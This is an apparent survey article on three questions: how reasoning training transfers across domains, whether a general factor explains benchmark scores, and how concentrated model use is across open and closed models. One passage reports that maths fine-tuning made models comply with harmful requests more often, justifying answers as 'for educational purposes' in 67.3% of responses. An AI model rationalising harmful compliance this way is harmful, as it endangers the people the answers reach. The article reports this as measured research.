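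Reinforcement learning may do less damage than fine-tuning because, as Huan and colleagues found, it changes the model's word choices much less. On a request for a resignation email, reinforcement learning moved 14 word pieces in the base model's ranking of likely next words, while fine-tuning moved 158. The fine-tuned model had picked up words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" from the maths solutions and used them where they didn't help.

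However, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that fine-tuning can transfer well if it goes on long enough. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. Over eight passes, scores in several other domains fell at first, then rose above the base model's. By the end, programming had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

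The scores also depended on the solutions used in training. Training on short human solutions of uneven quality cut the programming score to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, raised it to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. Countdown teaches almost no science, so the model probably learned to try an approach, check it and go back. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse on every test, even with the better data.

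Ren and colleagues also found negative transfer in safety, which tests of reasoning alone would not have detected. After training on long maths solutions, models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Excuses of this kind appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model.

Other comparisons of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are just as divided. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on maths preserves other skills better than fine-tuning does, but adds little to them. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data, and *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds neither method clearly better for models that handle both images and text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning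 for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, treats the question as unsettled. The method alone evidently does not determine how far maths training transfers.

### Transfer between other domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer in more directions. They assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in maths, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and tables. For each of two Qwen2.5 base models, they trained six copies on 3,000 problems each, with a different domain for each copy, and a seventh copy on all 18,000 problems.

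Maths, programming and science scores rose after training in almost any domain. Scores on logic, simulation and table tasks rose much less unless the model was trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the base models' pretraining data included a lot of maths, code and science, so training on any kind of reasoning brought out what the models had already learned.

Training on the mixture did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. This is encouraging for building a single general model, though the mixture contained six times as many problems. Cheng and colleagues also reported the version of each model with the highest average score on the test tasks, which probably inflates the results slightly.

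Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. These are the gains in points between the first and last steps of training:

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
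| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved maths performance almost as much as training on maths did, but training on maths did little to improve logic performance. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then maths lost 12.9 points on the science test, while one trained on maths and then science ended 2.5 points above a model trained on science alone.

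In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), maths training raised a base model's average on logic puzzles by 13.4 points and lowered its programming average by 3.2. Training on Countdown alone lowered its programming score from 67.5% to 29.6%. By contrast, Ren and colleagues saw programming improve after Countdown training, but their model was larger and learned from long written solutions, whereas Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

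Studies disagree about whether maths is a good domain to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, rank it among the least useful of six domains for improving performance on the others. For example, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for maths. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks maths as the best of four domains, which include database queries and general reasoning. However, it compares the minimum accuracies guaranteed by a statistical bound instead of measured accuracies. Testing on one set of target tasks therefore cannot settle whether maths transfers well.

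*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. It compares 18 publicly available models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they were built from. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains used for training and fell by an average of 3.2 points in other domains. The changes in other domains ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points, and 12 of the 18 models got worse there.

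These models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, one on maths, one on programming, and one on knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. None improved significantly outside its own domain overall, although maths training helped with programming. When they repeated the maths experiment with a different starting model, it gained a small but statistically significant 1.4 points outside maths, so the weak transfer in the first experiment may depend partly on the starting model.

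Training on tasks without checkable answers can improve a model's performance on tasks that have them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring each reply for quality. The trained model's score on MATH500, a maths test, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% it reached when trained on maths problems with checked answers. Transfer from maths to chat was weaker. Maths training raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, from 4.3% to 29.9%, compared with 61.2% after chat training.

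### No agreed distance between tasks

A gain on a held-out task is more impressive if the task is very different from the training tasks, but there is no standard way to measure that difference. Hu and colleagues divide tasks by whether they have a fixed logical structure, which fits their finding that training on maths improves programming but not law or medicine. This division does not explain why programming performance fell in some of Li and colleagues' experiments.

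Yang, Liu and colleagues use the training process itself. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would most quickly raise a model's loss on a task, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two tasks, a small training step of size η on task 1 changes the loss on task 2 by about

−η (g₁ · g₂)

When the gradients for two tasks point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on one task reduces the loss on the other. This is an approximation that holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as the model learns, so Yang, Liu and colleagues recalculate the similarity throughout training.

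Another approach is to look at which parts of the network each task relies on. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 24 pairs of tasks, the more parts two tasks shared, the more training on one damaged the other. Freezing the shared parts during training provided evidence that changes to them contributed to the damage. Two tasks can evidently depend on the same weights but require different values for them. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes a way to use a model's internal features to predict, before any training, which domains will gain or lose. Until one of these measures becomes standard, readers need to see the score for every held-out task and judge for themselves how far each one is from the training tasks.

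### Pretraining may already contain the held-out task

The rules of VTAB and FLAN make clear what the researchers left out of their own training, but they are harder to apply to a model pretrained on much of the web. The pretraining data may include the test questions with their answers (called contamination) or thousands of similar problems.

Researchers usually remove duplicates to keep test problems out of the training data. Hu and colleagues checked that their training sets did not overlap with their tests. Cheng and colleagues removed a problem if its full text appeared inside another, which cut their maths collection by 27.2%. They chose this rule because looser matching wrongly flagged problems that only started the same way, but it misses reworded problems. Neither check covers the data that Alibaba or another developer used for pretraining.

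New test questions protect better against memorised answers. Cheng and colleagues generated a fresh set of logic puzzles, and Yin and colleagues included the 2026 AIME exam, held after the release of the Qwen3 models they trained. But when a model trained on decades of competition maths is tested on this year's exam, it is still only generalising to new examples of a familiar kind of task. If Cheng and colleagues are right about pretraining, many of the large gains in maths after training on other domains are not cross-task generalisation in the strict sense.

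### Sensitivity to the format of the prompt

A model can also lose marks because the test presents questions in an unfamiliar way, even when its knowledge of the subject is unchanged. Li and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles using one template, the fixed text around each question, and then gave it the same maths test with three templates. It scored 73.2% with the template from its training, 3.2% with a plain one and 1.8% with one normally used for Qwen models.

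Scores on a left-out task can also rise because training in any domain can teach a model to put its answer where the grading program looks for it. In experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, scores on a four-option science test started at 8% to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Maths training raised the score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so much of the gain may come from better answer formatting rather than better science.

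Researchers can check for this by trying several templates or by reading the mistakes. Yin and colleagues sorted errors on MATH500 into faulty reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer. Formatting errors fell from 1.8% of the base model's answers to 0.8% after chat training, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so most of the improvement came from better reasoning.

### The choice of control

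Transfer gain is the difference between a trained model's score and a control's, so a weak control makes any training look good. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.6% on MATH500 in a study by Yin and colleagues and about 40% in one by Yang, Wang and colleagues, presumably because prompts, settings and grading differed. Maths training then added 8.2 points in the first study and 25.7 in the second.

One remedy is to start from a model that already follows instructions. Li and colleagues trained both such a model and a base model on maths. On a set of logic puzzles called Zebra, the base model's score rose from 0.3% to 21.5%, but the instruction-trained model's score fell from 31.5% to 29.7%, so the apparent gain in logic disappeared. On another set, about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the instruction-trained model still improved from 10.1% to 25.0%, so some of the transfer remained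 under the better control.

Another option is to train the control too, but with random rewards. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved greatly at maths even when the rewards were random or wrong. Comparing the model with such a control would show how much of a gain comes from practice in answering and how much from learning which answers are right.

Researchers can also let the control attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME problems, the smaller base model in Cheng and colleagues' study caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, so training had mainly made it more reliable on problems it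 could already solve. On the Zebra puzzles, which were part of the training, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts.

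## Whether one general factor explains scores across tasks

Training experiments show how one model changes when it learns something new. Researchers can also study, without training a model, how far strengths and failures spread across tasks. They take a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and find how few numbers per model are enough to reproduce it. If one number is nearly enough, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounts for much of the variation in the scores.

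The idea of a general factor comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a single "general intelligence" was responsible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. The share is often higher for language models, but the reasons may be quite different.

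### Correlations and principal components

The starting point is a correlation matrix, which shows the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Epoch AI computed one for 17 benchmarks, where every pair had at least five models in common. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The median correlation was 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, the median was 0.79, and for pairs from different categories it was not much lower, at 0.68.

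Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Researchers standardise the scores beforehand, so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they require the squared weights to add up to 1. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

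Suppose that K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r. The best weights are then equal, and the first component has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r. The total variance is K, so the first component's share is

[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

If 17 benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component explains (1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17, or about 75%, of the variance in scores. Each of the other 16 components explains less than 2%.

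Some of the first component's share of the variance can come from chance, because unrelated benchmarks will show some correlation when there are few models. To account for this, researchers use parallel analysis. They shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times, and keep a component only if it explains more variance than nearly all of its counterparts in the shuffled data. In a table of 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance, when it needed more than 41% to pass this test.

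### Factor analysis

Principal component analysis treats everything in a score as information about the model's abilities. But scores also depend on quirks of the benchmark, such as errors in the answer key or an unusual answer format. Factor analysis allows for these. With a single factor, it assumes that

x = λf + e

where x is a model's standardised score on a benchmark, f is the model's position on the factor, and e is an error specific to that benchmark. The loading λ measures how closely the benchmark follows the factor.

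Under this assumption, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If all the correlations are 0.73, each loading is √0.73, or 0.85. The factor accounts for the square of the loading, or 73%, of each benchmark's variance, and the other 27% is specific to the benchmark. Principal component analysis gives 75% for the same data because the component includes a little of the benchmark-specific variance.

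Kearns (2026), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. A factor-based method predicted scores better than principal components on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

### A scale for ability and difficulty

Both methods work best with a full table, which is hard to get because developers seldom test new models on old benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

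score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-5 would score 93% and GPT-4o 28%.

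A program adjusts all the values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The resulting scale can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used to test each one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to a growing collection of results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to its *Methodology*, the index combines item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams, with Bayesian modelling, which estimates how uncertain each result is. The units are arbitrary because doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would adding 100 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI chose units that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at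 150.

### How much one dimension leaves out

Ho and colleagues checked how well a single capability number reproduced the real scores. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

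In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham found a similar pattern with principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance, well below the 75% in the worked example. This may be because he used only benchmarks created since 2023, so his table had fewer of the older, much weaker models that make all benchmarks look alike. He also had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from similar models.

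Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. However, the component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and later components were consistent with noise.

Studies of other benchmarks have also found one large factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the first component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

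The results were different for tasks from psychology laboratories. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 such tasks. In one, the model says whether a letter matches the one two steps back in a sequence. In another, it bets on whether its own answer is right. The first component accounted for only 39% of the variance, and a second also passed the parallel analysis. Unreliable scores are probably not the main reason, because every task except the betting one gave consistent results, and there were still two components when that task was left out.

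Haznitrama and colleagues gave models three psychological tests that they had adapted. The models' average score across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on one part, a set of picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. The study tested at most ten models, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation for the puzzles. Still, a strong general factor among popular benchmarks doesn't guarantee that scores on a new kind of test will correlate with it.

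### Why early studies found three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that their capabilities were "not monolithic". They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied 591 models on 12 tests and instead reported a strong general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

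These findings are more alike than they seem, because both teams found that abilities overlap. Burnell and colleagues described the overlap as correlation between their three factors. Kearns reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, and a general factor could produce these correlations. Ilić and Gignac gave the overlap a factor of its own. A model with only one factor fitted their data badly, and when they allowed two, the factors correlated at 0.78. They settled on a general factor that affected all 12 tests and a weaker one for knowledge and for reading and writing.

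The choice of tests probably mattered too. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that only measure how well a model predicts text, and these formed the language modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac's tests had more in common because most came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model also didn't meet the usual standards for a good fit, which they attributed to having only 29 models.

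### Differences between models are not breadth

A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not how broad any of them is. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% in maths, and 5%, 10% and 15% in law. The correlation is 1, and one factor accounts for all of the variance, although every model is bad at law. Suppose instead ten models all score between 89% and 91% on every benchmark, with the small differences due to chance. These models are broad, but the analysis would find no general factor.

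An ability can also be missing from the results because no benchmark tests it or because the models hardly differ on it, as *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out. The number of components that pass a parallel analysis is therefore a minimum for the number of separate abilities. The only upper limit the paper derives is one less than the number of models. With 156 models, that limit is 155, which is too high to be useful.

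### Size, date and related models

A general factor may also arise simply because some models are larger or newer than others. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and so do newer ones. A recent model, for example, will outrank GPT-2 on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates will tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

Researchers can test this by predicting each model's scores from its size or release date and analysing only what is left over. Three studies did so:

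| Study | What the researchers removed | Largest component's share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models, 19 reasoning tasks | Number of weights | about 62% | about 49% |
| Hou and colleagues, 54 models, 13 psychological tasks | Number of weights | 39% | 27% |

The share fell each time, but a large component remained. Size and date therefore explain part of the general factor, but probably not all of it. These corrections are imperfect because the number of weights leaves out the amount and quality of training data, and Krakauer assumed that scores rise in a straight line over time.

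Kearns goes further and calls the general factor "illusory", a stand-in for size. A standard factor analysis of his data gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. His own method gave three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. This method took account of size, but it also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve without taking account of size, the factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, so this result is poor evidence that the factor was only size.

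Whether size should count as a distortion is also debatable. If adding weights and data improves a model at most tasks, the general factor reflects a real effect of scale, and a company choosing a model to build on can use it whatever its cause. Controlling for size makes more sense when testing whether one ability supports another, since two unrelated abilities could both improve with scale.

Another problem is that public leaderboards contain many adapted versions of the same base models. If half of a table's rows are copies of a strong model and half are copies of a weak one, all the benchmarks on which the two differ will correlate strongly with one another, but the table will contain only two independent models, even if it has hundreds of rows. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Hou and colleagues averaged the models within each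 of 23 families and still found two components. Even unrelated families are not fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same web text.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the answer. Haznitrama and colleagues needed scores for more than 100 models, which limited them to benchmarks that many people already use. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their scale, even with no change in the models.

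### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor strengthened and then weakened. He divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, which largely removes the effect of time. On the same five benchmarks (general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of maths), the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024.

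His explanation is that AI companies at first all improved their models by using bigger networks and more data, so the models differed mainly in scale. Later, companies began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length, write code or use tools.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each period included only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and models near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if the models haven't specialised. Krakauer's most striking figure, a fall to 64% after September 2024, comes from four models on four benchmarks, too few for a parallel analysis. In every group large enough to test, only one component passed the test.

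Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations left after removing the first component were negative, which he takes as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. For example, models that were better than expected at primary-school maths tended to be worse than expected at graduate-level science. But removing a general component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. If five benchmarks have equal weights and similar leftover variance, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the differences between pairs may still be informative.

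### The case for a single scale

Ho and colleagues agree that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest option, and they defend that choice by showing how well the number predicts other measures. Their main example is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Their capability scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

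This shows that combining benchmarks is usually better than relying on one. It is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability, because both measures rise over time and the time-horizon tasks are all about software. Both measures also showed progress speeding up in 2024, but *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a shared flaw in measurement could have caused this.

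The same post objects to reading the scale literally, comparing the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Ho and colleagues reply that many uses of their scale don't require an intuitive meaning for each unit. This works for ranking models, since stretching part of the scale would not change their order, but less well for measuring the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, which is a real doubling only if a unit means the same thing at both levels.

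Narrower scores are also useful for choosing a model. Epoch AI publishes separate scales for maths and software engineering, and these can reverse a ranking, as they did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very good in its own field.

### One ability or many separate efforts?

Even a strong general factor doesn't show why models improve at many things together. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

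Burnham sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might spend the money even if training on one task helped with many others. Experiments with held-out tasks test this more directly and have found both broad gains and losses.

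Burnham suggests another test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that models have not trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. The picture puzzles used by Haznitrama and colleagues are a small step toward such a test.

The answer matters most to companies with unusual tasks. In a deep world, a high general score would be a good reason to expect a model to handle those tasks. In a contingent world, it would mainly show that the developer had worked on the tasks that benchmarks cover, so a company with other needs would have to run its own tests.

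## How many systems depend on how few models

Developers have a good reason to use the same model if it does well at many tasks, but benchmark scores don't show how many do. Researchers estimate this by counting downloads, tracing which models derive from which, mapping the products that use each model, and measuring each model's share of paid use. Commercial products are the hardest to count because many companies don't disclose which model a product runs on.

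### Counting downloads

Most of the data comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models, which other people can download and adapt. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on the site between June 2020 and August 2025.

Downloads are only loosely related to use, because some software fetches the same model over and over without anyone using it. For example, automatic tests for a tool called vLLM download a small model named OPT-125M. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and for their main trends they ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

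Download counts can also understate how much a model is used, and this error is harder to correct than overstatement. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it for a very large deployment. The counts are also skewed towards small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, cites Hugging Face figures from August 2026 showing that, among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion account for 1%.

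Download totals from different sources may not be comparable. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Lambert and Brand counted about 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which at a constant rate would be less than a billion in six months. Downloads may have grown quickly after February, but the two sources probably also count them differently.

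### Family trees of models

A model's derivatives include fine-tuned copies and quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Developers who publish a derivative on Hugging Face can record which model they started from, and researchers can join these records into family trees.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which models were built from others, using data on 1.86 million models. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's base model, and developers had built further models on only two of those. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep. FLUX.1-dev, an image-generation model, had the most direct descendants.

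Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions that developers attach to their models, such as the licence, language and task. On average, the descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent's. Developers evidently tend to change a given base model in similar ways. But this is weak evidence about whether the models share failures, because the comparison did not include their outputs.

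The family trees understate how common shared ancestry is because they leave out any link that a developer didn't record and count different sizes of a model as separate base models. For example, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B belong to different families, although both are from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series.

### Which base models have the most derivatives

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models. They count another model as a derivative if it has more than five downloads and its developer names one of the 1,500 as its base. They exclude copies merely converted to run on a personal computer.

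By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share for Meta's Llama models fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. February may have been unusual, because Alibaba released a new series of Qwen models that month, but Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40% or more from May 2025 onward.

Running totals change more slowly than monthly shares. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. By the end of November, the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Fortune reported that Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000 in August, about twice Hugging Face's figure for that month.

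Qwen's derivatives made up about 5% of the 2.96 million public models on Hugging Face at the end of July. That percentage is a poor measure of Qwen's importance, because 85.6% of all the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Qwen's 69% share is a better guide to what developers choose when they adapt a prominent language model, though it doesn't show how many people use the adapted models.

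### Which products use which model

Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem Graphs*, tried to map dependence from training data to products. They linked each dataset, model and application to whatever its developers needed to build it. In March 2023 the map had 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications, with 356 links between them.

A map of this kind can show dependence across several layers. Microsoft Word, for example, included Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The map also shows hubs, items that many others depend on directly. One was The Pile, a collection of text that Meta, Microsoft, Stanford and at least three other organisations had used to train models. Another was the ChatGPT API, which let other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's model.

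The map can't be used to work out market shares, because Bommasani and colleagues chose items partly for their prominence. They also relied on what companies had made public in papers, press releases and news reports. For commercial products, they found the links were often "almost entirely unknown". In the same month, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that gave no details of how it had built the training data, so the map was also incomplete for training data.

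### Shares of paid use

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, don't appear in Hugging Face's download figures. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that these models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If that is roughly right, the most detailed data on dependence covers only the smaller part of the market.

Figures for individual closed models come mainly from surveys and companies' own statements. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), based on a Menlo Ventures survey of American businesses, estimated that 40% of these businesses' spending on access to language models went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and the estimate is now a year old. Spending also gives more weight to expensive models, so these percentages are not the share of products that use each company's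 models.

Records of actual requests avoid some of these problems. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens, or word pieces, that each model processes. Lambert and Brand report that in January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens processed there by leading open models and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Xiaomi's model had come out the month before. Meta's share had fallen to zero from a peak of 37.4% a year earlier.

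Qwen led in downloads and derivatives but not in use on OpenRouter. One reason is that people often download small Qwen models, whereas OpenRouter customers tend to use large models. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter unrepresentative because it offers a limited choice of models and attracts people who want models that are hard to get elsewhere. Its records also omit companies that pay OpenAI directly.

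### A single number for concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index H is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. H is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for a market split equally among n models. 1/H is therefore the number of equal-sized models that would make a market just as concentrated, here 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

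If each user has one model, the index H is also the probability that two users chosen at random have the same one. This makes it a natural measure of how widely a single fault could spread, although two users of the same model won't necessarily run into the same fault.

The published shares are enough to estimate the index for several parts of the market. The estimates below are ranges because some shares are not listed. The low end is the index if many tiny suppliers split the remainder, and the high end is the index if as few suppliers as possible split it.

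| What is being shared out | Largest shares | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of prominent open language models, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Qwen 69%, Llama 11% | 0.49–0.51 | about 2 |
| Spending by American businesses, late 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 0.28–0.29 | about 3.5 |
| Tokens for leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | 0.17–0.27 | 4 to 6 |
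| Downloads of models published on Hugging Face from August 2024 to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | lmstudio-community 16.4%, DeepSeek 9.6% | 0.05–0.06 | about 20 |

The number of models therefore ranges from two to about twenty, depending on what is counted. The last row is much less concentrated partly because it includes models for images, speech and video as well as text.

The same market can look far more concentrated when measured by the share of models that receive most of the downloads, mostly because so many published models are rarely downloaded. According to the August figures in 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face received 99.2% of the downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 of 2.96 million models, and if they had equal shares, the index would be close to zero.

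Concentration has fallen as well as risen. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration then dropped steeply, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion led thousands of people to publish their own adaptations. It began to rise again in 2025 with the success of DeepSeek and Qwen.

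### Why counting brands can mislead

Suppose the companies with 30% and 50% of the market in the example above both adapted their models from the same base model. The index for brands is still 0.38. But the base models have shares of 80% and 20%, so their index is 0.68, which is equivalent to a market with 1.5 equal-sized models.

The largest share in the last row of the table belongs to lmstudio-community, a group that mainly repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently. It and two similar groups had over 22% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculate some of their results by crediting each download to the developer of the base model.

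A model released under one company's name can also be built from another company's model. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the most downloaded models of its size, by fine-tuning a Qwen model. Counting models by country can obscure the same kind of dependence. According to figures in 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones.

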